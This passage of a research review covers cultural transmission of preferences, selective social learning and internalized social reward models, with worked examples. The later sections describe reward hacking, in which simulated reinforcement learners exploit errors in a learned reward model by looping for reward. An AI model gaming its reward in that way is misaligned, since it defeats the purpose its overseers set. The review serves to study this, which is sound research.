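Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also tried the reverse case, in which an impartial society formed new attachments mainly within groups. Its values did not narrow, because someone who already values everybody has nothing to revise when she grows fond of a neighbour. The researchers call this a "moral ratchet effect", but the simulation included only positive attachments. Hatred did narrow the values of individual learners in their model, so the values of a society where new hatreds kept forming might well narrow again.

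These simulations do not show when a majority absorbs a minority's values and when the minority's values last. Economists had already proposed an answer, but it depends on parents making an effort to pass on their values, which the simulations leave out.

### Why minorities may try harder

*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) models a population in which every adult has one of two traits, such as different attitudes to risk or degrees of patience. Each adult has one child, who starts without any preference. With some probability, the parent persuades the child to adopt the parent's trait. A child who isn't persuaded takes the trait of a person picked at random from the population, such as a teacher or a friend.

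Suppose a share q of families would rather have a weekly day of rest than an extra day's pay, and the others would rather have the pay. Let r be the success rate of the rest families and p that of the pay families. A child in a rest family ends up valuing rest with probability r + (1 − r)q. A child in a pay family does so only if her parent fails and she then meets someone who values rest, which has probability (1 − p)q. The share in the next generation is

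new q = q × [r + (1 − r)q] + (1 − q) × (1 − p)q

Multiplying this out and subtracting the old q leaves

change in q = q(1 − q)(r − p)

A trait therefore spreads when the parents who hold it succeed more often than the other parents. If the two rates are equal, the shares don't change and both traits survive. In the averaging example, by contrast, any outside influence narrows the gap between families, and harder-working caregivers could only slow this. The results differ because a child in Bisin and Verdier's model takes on one whole trait instead of a blend of the two.

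If the rates were fixed and unequal, the more successful trait would replace the other. But in the model, parents choose how hard to try based on how common their trait is. Effort is a burden, and it is wasted on a child who would have picked up the parent's trait anyway. When a fifth of families value rest, rest parents have much more reason to try than pay parents, because an unpersuaded child has an 80% chance of ending up with the other preference in a rest family but only a 20% chance in a pay family.

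If the cost of effort is half the square of the success rate, a parent's best success rate is this chance multiplied by how much the parent would mind. Bisin and Verdier call the second quantity the parent's intolerance. Let it be 0.6 for rest families and 0.3 for pay families, so that r = 0.6(1 − q) and p = 0.3q. These numbers are chosen for illustration and do not come from data. Starting with 1,000 families and q = 0.2, one generation goes as follows:

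| | 200 rest families | 800 pay families |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| Children persuaded by their parent | 96 | 48 |
| Children left unpersuaded | 104 | 752 |
| Unpersuaded children who come to value rest (20%) | 21 | 150 |

Now 96 + 21 + 150 = 267 children value rest, so the share rises from 0.2 to 0.267. The formula gives the same increase, 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.48 − 0.06) = 0.067. After five generations the share is just over half, and it settles at 2/3, where both success rates are 0.2. A society that started at 0.9 would fall to the same share. Rest families end up in the majority because they mind twice as much when their children adopt the other preference, regardless of how many such families there were at first or whether resting is good for people.

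At 2/3, the two groups' efforts cancel out. If every parent stopped trying, the shares would stay the same and parents would save themselves the effort. Bisin and Verdier conclude that parents collectively put too much effort into shaping their children's preferences. But if only one family stopped, its child would just be more likely to grow up with the other preference.

### When diversity dies out

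Minorities don't always survive in the model. In a version that Bisin and Verdier call "It takes a village to raise a child", a parent can succeed only if the first role model the child meets has the same trait as the parent. Parents in a small minority have little reason to try, because the role model will usually have the other trait. With the same intolerances of 0.6 and 0.3 and the same cost of effort, the preference for rest takes over completely if its share starts above 1/3 and dies out if it starts below. The minority that started at 0.2 and grew to 2/3 in the first version therefore disappears in this one. Whether a minority lasts depends on whether its families can succeed without outside support. Bisin and Verdier find that diversity survives again when parents can choose the people their child meets, for instance by choosing a neighbourhood or school.

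Diversity also depends on *imperfect empathy*, the assumption that parents judge their children's choices by their own preferences. A parent who values rest thinks a daughter who works seven days a week has chosen badly, even if the daughter is content. Bisin and Verdier (2001) found that if parents judged by the child's preferences instead, the population would converge on a single kind of preference. Imperfect empathy is plausible for religion but less so for tastes that parents regret, since a father who wishes he didn't smoke is unlikely to encourage his daughter to smoke.

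Natural selection would also tend to remove diversity. If parents had no choice about effort and people with one trait had more children, that trait would take over. Letting parents choose only how many children to have doesn't preserve diversity, because parents in the majority can expect their children to turn out like them and so choose to have more. When parents choose both their effort and the size of their family, a mixed population can be stable again.

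Bisin and Verdier write in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization* that the persistence of ethnic and religious traits motivated much of this work. Because the model was built to explain that persistence, the persistence is weak evidence for it. Measuring how closely children resemble their parents and the people around them would provide better evidence.

### Risk and trust in German families

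Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2008), in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes*, looked for both kinds of resemblance in German household survey answers from 3,751 children and both of their parents. The children were 25 years old on average, and about 40% lived apart from both parents. Respondents rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and said how far they agreed with three statements about trusting other people. In separate experiments, answers to these questions had predicted how people behaved with real money.

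Children resembled their mothers and fathers about equally in willingness to take risks. If one parent was one standard deviation more willing than average, the child was about 0.16 standard deviations more willing. If both parents were, the child was about 0.32 standard deviations more willing, a difference as large as that associated with being 15 years younger. Children also resembled their parents in trust, their mothers more than their fathers. Firstborn children resembled their parents in attitudes to risk more than their younger siblings did.

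The resemblance was also quite specific. Parents who were more cautious about money than about driving tended to have children with the same pattern, so it is unlikely that families merely used the 0-to-10 scale in similar ways. Couples also resembled each other, so a child with one cautious parent is more likely to have a second. This was true even of couples who had married within the past year or so, which suggests that people choose partners with similar attitudes.

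An effect of 0.32 is sizeable, but a family's unusual preferences would still fade within a few generations. If the effect held in every generation and people always married someone as bold as themselves, the grandchildren of a couple one standard deviation bolder than average would be 0.10 standard deviations above average, and the great-grandchildren 0.03. This calculation probably overstates how fast the difference fades, because a single survey answer is a noisy measure of an attitude.

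A difference between regions could last longer, since the people around a child may influence her in the same way as her parents. Dohmen and colleagues compared children across 97 German regions and found that the average attitudes to risk and trust in a region predicted a child's attitudes, even after accounting for those of the parents. This also held for children still living at home, who had presumably not picked the region to suit themselves. To check that the region wasn't responsible for the resemblance within families, the researchers assigned each child random "parents" from the same region, and repeated this 500 times. The children resembled these strangers slightly, but much less than they resembled their real parents.

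These results fit the two routes of transmission in Bisin and Verdier's model, from the parent and from the wider population. They don't show that parents with unusual attitudes try harder to pass them on. A direct test would be to see whether parents whose attitudes are rare in their region have more influence on their children than parents whose attitudes are common there.

### Genes and shared circumstances

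People in the same region may be alike without influencing one another, which is Manski's third explanation for why members of a group behave alike. If a region's main employer closes, parents, children and neighbours may all become more cautious at once. Controlling for the parents' attitudes removes only part of this effect, because a parent's survey answer doesn't capture everything the family has been through.

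Genes are a more serious alternative explanation for the resemblance within families. Dohmen and colleagues said in 2008 that their data were not well suited to separating genetic inheritance from imitation and deliberate teaching. In the version published in 2012, they still argued that socialisation is important. They found, for example, that children's attitudes to risk were more like their parents' if the children had fewer siblings or the family fought less.

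Spörlein, Kristen and Schmidt (2024), in *The intergenerational transmission of risk and trust attitudes*, repeated the study with German twins and largely the same survey questions. Identical twins share all of their DNA, and fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins are more alike in an attitude than fraternal twins, the extra similarity is probably genetic. Doubling the difference between the correlations for the two kinds of twins gives a simple estimate of how much of the variation in that attitude is due to genes.

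If the correlation is 0.30 for identical twins and 0.15 for fraternal twins, genes account for 2 × (0.30 − 0.15) = 30% of the variation. That explains all of the resemblance between identical twins, so shared upbringing accounts for none of the variation. If the fraternal correlation were 0.25, genes would account for 10% and shared upbringing for 20%. In both cases, the other 70% comes from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error.

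The actual results were like the first case. Spörlein and colleagues found that most of the variation in children's attitudes came from experiences that siblings don't share, followed by genes, and that the shared family environment did not matter. Genes explained essentially all of the correlation between parents and children, and family conditions such as those in the 2012 study did not change it.

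The finding about the shared environment would not be decisive by itself. If the two effects of 0.16 came entirely from upbringing, they would explain only about 6% of the variation between children by a rough calculation, which a twin study could easily miss. The finding about parents and children is more direct and harder to reconcile with socialisation. However, twin studies assume that parents and others treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal ones, and if that is wrong, they overstate the role of genes. They also count a parent's influence on one twin but not the other as unshared experience. Spörlein and colleagues add that their sample had a different mix of ages from the original one.

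The twin results are also evidence against the regional finding. Twins who grow up together share a region as well as a home, so any strong regional influence should have made them more alike regardless of their genes.

If parents pass on a trait mainly through their genes, they can't pass it on more reliably when it becomes rare, so the process that protects minorities in Bisin and Verdier's model would be missing. But attitudes to risk and trust may be poor traits for testing whether that process exists, because few parents work as hard at making a child cautious as at raising her in their religion. Genes also can't explain changes as fast as the one in attitudes to same-sex marriage, since a population's genes hardly change in a generation.

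## Deciding whose preferences to learn from

People often have some say in whom they learn from, though children can't choose their parents, and the researchers in the discounting experiments chose which peer each participant would watch. Copying someone helps only if they want what the learner wants, and the learner seldom knows that in advance. For example, it wouldn't help a vegan in an unfamiliar restaurant to copy a regular who knows the menu well but always orders steak.

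Most research on whom to copy concerns skill and status. Sticklebacks copy the fish that find the most food, chimpanzees copy older and higher-ranking individuals, and children often copy adults rather than other children. These rules work well when everyone wants the same thing, such as food. In *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2025) work out what a learner should do when people want different things.

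### Finding someone with similar tastes

In their model, the reward a learner can expect from copying someone depends on how competent that person is and how similar their utility function is to hers. Taylor-Davies and colleagues then assume that everyone is equally competent, so only similarity matters. They score a person's liking for each feature from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning indifference:

similarity = Σ |own − 0.5| × (1 − |own − other's|)

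The first factor gives no weight to features the learner doesn't care about. Suppose the vegan scores meat at 0 and spice at 0.5, meaning she is indifferent to spice. Another vegan who loves spice (0 and 1) has a similarity to her of 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. The steak eater (1 and 0.5) is also indifferent to spice but has a similarity of 0.

She can't see these scores, so she infers them from people's choices by inverse planning and calculates her expected similarity to each person. She then chooses whom to copy using the softmax rule, with expected similarity in place of utility. If β = 5 and she is sure of both diners' tastes, she copies the other vegan 92% of the time.

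In the first experiment, participants steered an avatar around a grid to collect yellow or purple gems, one color of which earned them more points. They watched two simulated agents, one that always took yellow gems and one that always took purple. Then the gems were out of sight, and participants chose between two paths after seeing which path each agent took. They followed the agent who shared their preference in 126 of 144 cases (87.5%). The result doesn't show whether they were copying the agent with the same taste or avoiding the one with the opposite taste, because with two agents and two paths, both strategies lead to the same choice.

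The sample size, pay and average duration match those in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023), so the two papers probably report the same data. The earlier paper also reports a test in which 72 participants chose between new gems of unknown value. On the first try, 50 followed the agent whose taste had matched theirs before, and on the second, 55 did. Another 78 participants had to choose which of two new agents to follow. They had never seen these agents choose between gems whose value they knew, but they had seen which of the original agents each one agreed with. On the first try, 52 followed the agent who agreed with their original match. On the second, only 41 did, which is about chance. The researchers suggest that some were curious about the gem they hadn't tried. Some participants may also have misunderstood the task,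 since 53 of the 150 mentioned choosing at random.

### From individuals to groups

Learning every stranger's tastes by watching them would take too long, so a learner may do better to infer a stranger's tastes from the group they seem to belong to. Taylor-Davies and colleagues cite a study in which five-year-olds did this, expecting an unfamiliar child to prefer the same activity as another child from the same ethnic group. Judging people by group also saves effort. *Balancing utility and cognitive cost in social representation* (2023) simulates learners who store other people's preferences in more or less detail, and weighs the benefit of choosing better people to copy against the mental effort the detail requires.

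In Taylor-Davies and colleagues' group model, each person belongs to one hidden group. The group influences both the person's utility function and a visible cue, such as a badge or an accent, without fully determining either. The utility function and the person's circumstances then produce their choices. The learner sees only cues and choices, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the groups and what their members tend to like.

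The visitor who met five tea drinkers knew that they all came from one village. Here the learner has to work out how many groups there are and who belongs to each. The model's prior, a Dirichlet process, allows any number of groups but favours a few large ones. Suppose the learner has sorted nine people into groups of six and three, and the prior's one parameter is set to 1. Before she looks at a tenth person's badge or choices, the probability that he belongs to the larger group is 0.6, to the smaller group 0.3, and to a new group 0.1.

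When she meets a stranger whose choices she has never seen, she averages over the groups he might belong to:

P(taste given badge) = Σ P(taste given group) × P(group given badge)

Taylor-Davies and colleagues present this as an account of what a learner should conclude, and leave open how people's minds arrive at it.

### How far to rely on a badge

At a hypothetical festival, the visitors form two equally large groups. In the first group, 90% wear a red badge and the rest wear a blue one. In the second, 10% wear red. A stranger with a red badge therefore has a 90% chance of belonging to the first group. The learner likes folk music and spicy food. The groups differ greatly in how much they like folk music but hardly at all in how much they like spicy food.

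| | Choosing a music tent | Choosing a food stall |
|---|---|---|
| First group: share with the learner's taste | 90% | 55% |
| Second group: share with the learner's taste | 10% | 45% |
| Chance that a stranger with a red badge shares it | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% | 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 54% |
| Odds that he shares it | 4.6 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

Suppose one of two unmarked tents has folk and the other has metal, and the stranger walks into the one he prefers. If she follows him, she has an 82% chance of hearing folk. If he instead chooses between two unmarked food stalls, one of them spicy, following him gives her a 54% chance of spicy food. If the right choice is worth 1 to her and the effort of checking for herself takes away 0.25, checking is worth 0.75 in both settings. Following him is worth 0.82 at the tents and 0.54 at the stalls, so she should follow him to the tent but check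 the stalls herself. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* models this kind of decision. In a game where people could either watch others or explore, its model captured how they weighed what they expected to learn from someone against what they could find out alone.

The badge should also count for less once she has seen the stranger choose. With a β of 2 and a utility difference of 1, as in the tea example, each choice shifts the odds by a factor of 7.4. In the music setting, the badge is therefore slightly weaker evidence than one observed choice. If she sees a stranger with a red badge pick a metal record, the chance that he shares her taste for folk falls from 82% to 38%.

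This calculation doesn't use her own badge, so she should still follow the red badge to the music even if she had picked up a blue one by mistake.

### Do people use groups this way?

Earlier findings on groups seemed to conflict. In many studies, children preferred to learn from people of their own sex or with their own accent. In others, they preferred adults to children of their own age, although they presumably didn't see themselves as adults. In Taylor-Davies and colleagues' account, a group cue matters only for what it predicts about how useful someone is, and the useful people may be in the learner's own group or in another. But adults are useful to children mainly because they know more, and the experiments don't test that part of the explanation because they kept competence constant.

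In the second experiment, 150 new participants collected items that varied in colour and shape, and each earned points for only one of these features. They watched four agents, two from a reddish group and two from a bluish one, make choices, but were not told about the groups. They then watched two new agents, one from each group, and chose between mystery boxes.

| Did the groups differ on the feature that mattered to the participant? | Participant's own colour | Choices that followed the group in question |
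|---|---|---|
| No | None | 63 of 120 (53%) followed one of the groups |
| No | Arbitrary | 57 of 120 (48%) followed their own colour |
| Yes | None | 98 of 124 (79%) followed the group with their taste |
| Yes | Same as the group with their taste | 91 of 116 (78%) followed that group |
| Yes | Same as the other group | 83 of 120 (69%) followed the group with their taste |

A simple bias towards one's own colour can explain only the fourth row. The last row is the best evidence for the model, because participants mostly followed the group that shared their taste even though they wore the other group's colour. The lower percentage suggests some were reluctant to do so. The statistical tests treated each person's choices as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

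Participants could also have done well by following whichever group they had agreed with more often. The third experiment, with 60 people, tested this by giving each participant the red group's taste in colour and the blue group's taste in shape, or the reverse. Before each choice, the researchers said which feature the hidden items differed on. Participants who had no group colour of their own followed the group that shared their colour preference in 63 of 87 choices about colour, and the group that shared their shape preference in 60 of 87 choices about shape. A learner who kept a single tally of agreement would have followed the same group for both features. A learner who kept separate tallies for colour and shape could also have switched groups, but Taylor-Davies and colleagues did not test this explanation because they regard keeping separate tallies as much the same as learning what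 each group likes.

Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, propose a simpler process. In their model, people learn to follow social features, such as others' success, when doing so has brought rewards. Across six experiments with 1,941 people, participants adjusted whom they learned from in response to rewards. A learner like this could come to trust red badges without thinking about what their wearers want. But she would first have to copy a few people, whereas a learner who infers preferences can benefit just from watching.

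*Copy the In-group* (Montrey and Shultz, 2022) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that people use groups only as information. In an online game with 540 adults, participants preferred to copy members of their own group, although the groups were arbitrary. This preference overrode how reliable, warm and competent the others seemed. Neither group had an advantage in the game, so favouring one's own may have done little harm. Yet in the second row of the table above, where the groups were equally uninformative, participants showed no such bias. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that people may combine the bias with inference, and rely more on the bias when groups are long established and the evidence about preferences is poor.

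All these agents knew what they wanted and where to find it, but real people may choose badly because they are still learning. *Social Learning via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ortmann, Dutt and Luhmann, 2024) simulates an observer who infers both how good two options are and what the person choosing believes about them. This observer could tell that a newcomer picked the wrong tent by mistake, but the paper does not test the model on people.

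### Using other people's results when tastes differ

A learner can use what others do without copying them exactly. Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, studied how people use information from others whose rewards are similar but not identical to their own. In their game, groups of four people played scientists collecting salt from alien oceans. Each player had a grid of 121 tiles and 14 clicks to collect as much as possible. Neighbouring tiles gave similar amounts. Each scientist wanted a different salt, but the four players' reward maps had a correlation of about 0.6, so a good area for one player was usually good for the others, though their best tiles differed. Players saw every teammate's choices and results.

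Witt and colleagues compared four models:

| Model | What a player does with a teammate's result |
|---|---|
| Asocial learning | Ignores it |
| Decision biasing | Becomes more likely to pick the same tile, whatever it yielded |
| Value shaping | Raises or lowers the value of that tile, depending on whether the result beat expectations |
| Social generalisation | Treats it as a noisy reading of her own map, which also changes her estimates for nearby tiles |

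In the fourth model, the player adds extra variance, the *social noise*, to each result from a teammate. Suppose she has no other information and her uncertainty about a tile has a variance of 1. A teammate's result then moves her estimate for that tile a fraction 1/(1 + social noise) of the way from her initial guess to that result, or 24% of the way if the social noise is 3.2. If she generalises as widely as the maps justify, her estimate for the next tile moves 88% as far. Like the spread of the reference group in Moutoussis and colleagues' model, the social noise reduces the weight of evidence from people who may differ from the learner.

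The researchers first let simulated players compete, and the best performers seeded the next generation. After 500 generations, all the players used social generalisation, whatever mixture of models they had started with, and their social noise averaged about 3.2. Social generalisation also best described more of the 128 human players than any other model, with a probability of about 0.98 after allowing for chance. When a teammate found a rich tile, players became more likely to choose that tile, but the increase was about twice as large for the tiles next to it, a pattern only social generalisation predicts.

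However, it seems to have best described only 57 of the 128 players. Their average social noise was 12.6, which by the calculation above would move an estimate by only 7%. They used their teammates' results less than they should have, and those who used them more earned more.

When Witt and colleagues lowered the correlation between the maps to 0.1, the asocial model described the 156 players best, so people's use of social information depended on its value. In another experiment, 132 people played both alone and in groups. They earned more in groups and did less exploring aimed at reducing uncertainty, which suggests that watching teammates partly replaced exploring.

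In Witt and colleagues' study, players saw the rewards and were about equally similar to all their teammates, so they didn't have to infer anyone's preferences or choose whom to learn from. In Taylor-Davies and colleagues' study, participants had to work out who was similar to them, but could use that knowledge only to pick a path. A fuller model would infer how similar each person is to the learner and set a separate social noise for each. Witt and colleagues leave open whether people would do this or just learn from whoever is most like them.

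### When a useful cue becomes a stereotype

Even when badges are accurate, a learner who judges by them alone will be wrong about some people. At the festival, she would ignore the 18% of people with blue badges who like folk. She can correct this by watching what individuals choose. After seeing someone with a blue badge choose folk three times, she should be 99% sure that he shares her taste, almost as sure as if he had worn no badge.

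The problem is worse if she chooses whom to watch by their badges. Suppose the crowd has changed and 70% of people with blue badges now like folk. A newcomer who starts with a uniform prior and meets two of them has a 9% chance of finding that both prefer metal. She would then estimate that only 1/4 of people with blue badges like folk. If she watches only people with red badges from then on, she will never discover her mistake, however carefully she reasons about what she sees. A learner who relies on rewards from copying has a similar problem, because she gets no rewards from people she doesn't copy.

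Some evidence supports parts of this process. In Montrey and Shultz's game, a preference for watching members of one's own group strengthened the bias towards copying them. Taylor-Davies and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adults chose whom to learn from according to cultural stereotypes about what men and women are good at. Their own experiments couldn't reveal the problem, because every participant watched equal numbers from both groups.

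A better experiment would let some participants choose whom to watch and show others equal numbers from each group. Once participants had learned which group shared their taste, the researchers would secretly swap the groups' tastes. If choosing whom to watch keeps people from learning about the group they avoid, those who could choose should take longer to notice the swap and lose more points. A second test would show participants two agents who make the same choices, one of them wearing the other group's badge. If people still avoided that agent after seeing it make several choices they agreed with, they would be treating the badge as more than evidence about taste. Both tests should include groups that people already belong to, since participants have little reason to hold on to a belief they formed minutes earlier about coloured shapes.

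### Copying someone without coming to want what they want

A learner can choose whom to copy without changing their own preferences. In their experiments, Taylor-Davies and colleagues fixed how many points each item was worth to each participant, and following an agent could not change those values. Participants learned where to find what they already wanted, like the fruit seller who switched to apples.

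The case is less clear when someone doesn't know her own taste. In an example from the 2023 paper, a traveller who knows nothing about the local food orders the same dish as a friend who usually shares her tastes. If she enjoys it, her utility function may not have changed, but her estimate of it has, as in Moutoussis and colleagues' account of patience.

Choosing whom to copy could even keep a learner's taste from changing. In the discounting example, the unsure learner moved by 0.89 towards a peer 2 units away, but would have moved by only 0.09 towards a peer 0.2 units away. Someone who looks for people like herself will therefore tend to keep the preferences she has, while a child attached to her caregiver can be influenced however much their values differ.

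Researchers could test whether copying changes taste by adding a final stage to the gem experiments. After following one group for some time, participants would choose among visible items all worth the same number of points. If they now favoured a feature that the group liked but that had never earned them anything, their own taste would probably have shifted. Repeating the choice a week later would help to rule out habit.

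## Turning a caregiver's approval into an internal reward

Someone who has followed others to the right gems can keep collecting them alone, because the gems are still worth points, but praise stops when the person who gives it leaves. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student doesn't care for them at first, but he keeps writing them after he graduates, when the mentor no longer reads his work.

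Ordinary reinforcement learning predicts the opposite. Suppose a learner estimates an action's value at 0.4, entirely because of praise, and after each try moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. After ten tries without praise the estimate is 0.14, and after fifty it is 0.002. The student would therefore go back to his old style.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose that the learner has an *internalized social reward model*, a learned predictor of the caregiver's approval that supplies reward when the caregiver is absent.

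### The learner's utility with and without the caregiver

The learner's utility adds a social reward to the reward from the environment, and the social part changes when the caregiver leaves:

caregiver present: U = environmental reward + caregiver's reward

caregiver absent: U = environmental reward + predicted caregiver's reward

For an ordinary reinforcement learner, the second term in the lower line is zero. The full model works in three steps.

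1. While the caregiver is present, the learner acts, receives both kinds of reward and adjusts its policy to get more of them.
2. The same experience provides training examples for the reward model. Each example pairs what the learner did, and where, with the approval that followed. The program adjusts the reward model to bring its predictions closer to the approval the caregiver really gave.
3. When the caregiver leaves, approval stops and so do new examples. The predictions take the place of approval, and the policy goes on learning from them.

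The learner only has to predict when the caregiver will be pleased. It doesn't have to infer the caregiver's values from her choices, as the girl does in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model of moral learning.

For the boy with the cake, keeping the larger piece is worth 3.5 without a scolding and giving it away is worth 2.5, so an ordinary learner would keep it once his mother was out of the house. If he has a reward model that correctly predicts the scolding's penalty of 2, keeping the piece is worth only 1.5 even when she is away, and he gives it away. If the model is poor and predicts a penalty of only 0.8, keeping the piece is worth 2.7 and he keeps it.

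Sending the mother out of the room would therefore no longer show whether he cares about the guest. His w is still 0.5, but he has come to dislike doing what she would scold him for. This dislike lasts as a taste would, but it concerns her reactions, not the guest's welfare.

### Three experiments on a grid

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested the model in simulation. In the first experiment, the learner moved around a 5-by-5 grid and received a reward of 0.4 for reaching the goal while the caregiver was there. They removed the caregiver after 6,000 episodes, or attempts at the task. The ordinary learner stopped heading for the goal, while the learner with a reward model kept heading for it.

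The second experiment tested whether the learner, which had trained in grids with one obstacle, could cope with grids that had five. The caregiver had never rewarded it in a five-obstacle grid, but the reward model's predictions were still good enough for it to learn the new task.

The third experiment added a second agent, and the caregiver rewarded the learner for helping it. The learner with a reward model kept helping after the caregiver had gone. It helps because it predicts approval for helping, unlike the helper in Ullman and colleagues' animations, whose own utility rises with the other agent's. The learner would therefore have no reason to help in ways that the caregiver had neither rewarded nor seemed likely to reward.

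Freezing the policy when the caregiver leaves would also stop the learner from losing what it had learned, but new obstacles change which actions are right. If the start and the goal are fixed and each obstacle fills one square, a single obstacle can go in 23 places on the grid, but five can be arranged in 33,649 ways. A learner with a frozen policy of going right and then up will hit an obstacle in many of these layouts. The caregiver likes the learner to reach the goal in every layout, and the learner can use this fact to find a new route by trial and error.

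For the internal reward to work, the learner needs time to practise, since knowing what earns approval doesn't tell it how to earn it. The reward model must also have learned which feature earns approval. If the goal had always been in the top corner during training, the model might predict approval for reaching the corner, and the learner would go there even after the goal had moved.

### Going round in circles

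A reward model trained on too little experience can reward the wrong behavior, which is worse than forgetting. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained one on a twelfth of the data, the learner found a loop that kept producing internal reward. It kept repeating the loop and reached fewer goals.

This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward by behaving in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) cites a similar definition by Skalse and colleagues, who call a substitute for the true reward hackable when increasing it can lower the true reward.

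A small error in the predicted reward can keep a learner from ever reaching the goal. Suppose the model correctly predicts 0.4 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, but wrongly predicts 0.05 for stepping onto a nearby square. A learner with a discount factor of 0.95 can step on and off that square forever, collecting 0.05 every second step. This is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.95²) = 0.51, more than the goal. Any error above 0.039 would make it worthwhile to step on and off the square again before going to the goal.

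Good average accuracy doesn't prevent this. A model can be right about 24 squares out of 25, and the learner will still settle on the one where the model overestimates the reward, because it seeks the highest predicted reward. The caregiver is no longer there to notice the error.

### Praise as a message

The reward model learns to reproduce praise as accurately as it can, which may be the wrong thing to learn. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) argue that people use praise and punishment mainly to tell a learner which actions are right, and expect the learner to interpret them as messages. A learner that adds them up as reward will misread them.

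Ho and colleagues give the example of a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to follow a path to the house and stay off the flowerbeds. She gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. If Fido only wants biscuits, he should walk back and forth along the path and never enter the house. They call this a *positive reward cycle*, a sequence of actions that returns the learner to where it started with a net gain.

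Suppose Fido gets a reward of 1 for each step forward, including the last one through the door, and a penalty of 0.5 for each step back. He is one step from the door, and his discount factor is 0.9. Going in is worth 1. Stepping back, coming forward again and then going in is worth −0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.21. He faces the same choice each time he returns to this spot, so he never goes in. His owner could stop this by raising the penalty for a step back to 1, which makes the detour worth only 0.71, or by giving biscuits only when he goes through the door.

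Ho and colleagues tested whether people avoid such cycles. In their first experiment, 39 adults helped train a "school" of 24 virtual dogs. Each dog took one step on a grid of nine tiles, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The 24 steps covered every possible move, so the researchers could calculate what a reward-maximizing dog would do given each person's feedback.

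Participants also said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing at all, as a check that the cycles would really tempt a dog. By their own answers, 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one positive reward cycle. One six-step loop through the garden and back to the start earned an average net reward of 1.20 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.61), on a scale where a shock was −1 and the treats were +1.

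The participants taught in different ways. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the communication account predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which neither account had predicted. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups. In a second version with 80 people, the results were nearly the same whether the scale offered physical rewards and punishments (36 of 40 created a cycle) or only praise and scolding (35 of 40).

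These participants never saw a dog exploit their feedback, since each dog took only one step. *Social is special* describes an earlier experiment in which people did see this. Some of the virtual dogs, programmed to maximize reward, went back along the path to collect more, and people kept rewarding them for it.

The objection is a more serious problem for the internalized social reward model than the looping in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulation. That looping came from a shortage of data, so more data should reduce it. But if a caregiver praises every step in the right direction, even a perfect copy of her praise will contain the same cycle. While she is there, she can at least see the looping and change her feedback, although the dog trainers mostly didn't.

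### How the model could answer

One answer is for the learner to interpret praise before turning it into an internal reward. Ho and colleagues describe a learner that uses Bayes' rule to infer the teacher's target policy. For instance, a learner might start with a probability of 0.5 that a step towards the house is right, and assume that the teacher praises right steps 90% of the time and wrong ones 10%. One word of praise raises the probability to 0.9, and a second raises it to 0.99. The learner gains almost no information from further praise, so it has no reason to walk back for more.

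But that learner ends up with a policy, which doesn't transfer well when the obstacles change. *Social is special* suggests a further step, in which the learner uses the praise to infer the whole sequence of actions the teacher has in mind, and uses that sequence to infer what the teacher finds rewarding at the end of it. The learner then adopts this as its own reward. An internal reward model trained on the inferred goal rather than on the praise would put all the reward at the door of the house, so it would avoid the cycle and still work in a new garden.

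This approach requires a more complicated learner, because the learner must have a theory of what teachers mean. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner needs no such theory, which may be an advantage in a model of very young children.

A simpler defence is also possible, because the experiments tested teachers, not learners. People may expect a dog or a child to understand praise as a message and be wrong. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a clear message to work as well as a harmful one, but this too is only evidence about expectations. Still, children whose parents praise every step of getting dressed don't usually undress to hear it again, so most of them must be doing more than adding up praise.

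### What would test it in children

All the evidence for the model comes from simulations of learners, which were designed to show that the mechanism can work. In the most direct human test, an adult would praise children for a helpful act, such as returning dropped toys by a particular route. The adult would then leave, and the experimenters would make sure the children believed nobody was watching. They would measure how long the children kept helping, and then block the route.

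A child who has formed a habit should get stuck, while a child with an internal reward for the outcome should look for another way to reach it. If the looping in the simulation has a human counterpart, children who have been praised only a few times should sometimes do things that resemble the praised act but miss its point, such as dropping toys so they can return them.

Success on these tests wouldn't be conclusive, because the act could have become rewarding just by occurring together with praise. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews evidence for a similar process in rats. In one study, rats learned that a signal came before sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar water unattractive by pairing it with a drug that causes sickness, but the rats kept pressing a lever to see the signal. Something can therefore remain rewarding after the original reward has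 lost its value, even if the learner has no model of a caregiver.

A second stage could help separate the explanations. Once the children were helping without praise, they would learn that the adult had been mistaken and the toys belonged on the floor. A child who had taken the praise as information about what is useful should then stop, while a child whose internal reward was only a record of past approval might carry on, as the rats did.

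Existing data on children don't show that a caregiver's approval becomes an internal reward. Cortes Barragan and Meltzoff (2026) found that, in Latino families, children aged four to seven were more likely to be generous if their caregivers strongly valued kindness. Like the agreement between mothers and children over moral dilemmas, this is only a correlation. The children also still lived with their caregivers, so the study can't show what happens when approval stops.

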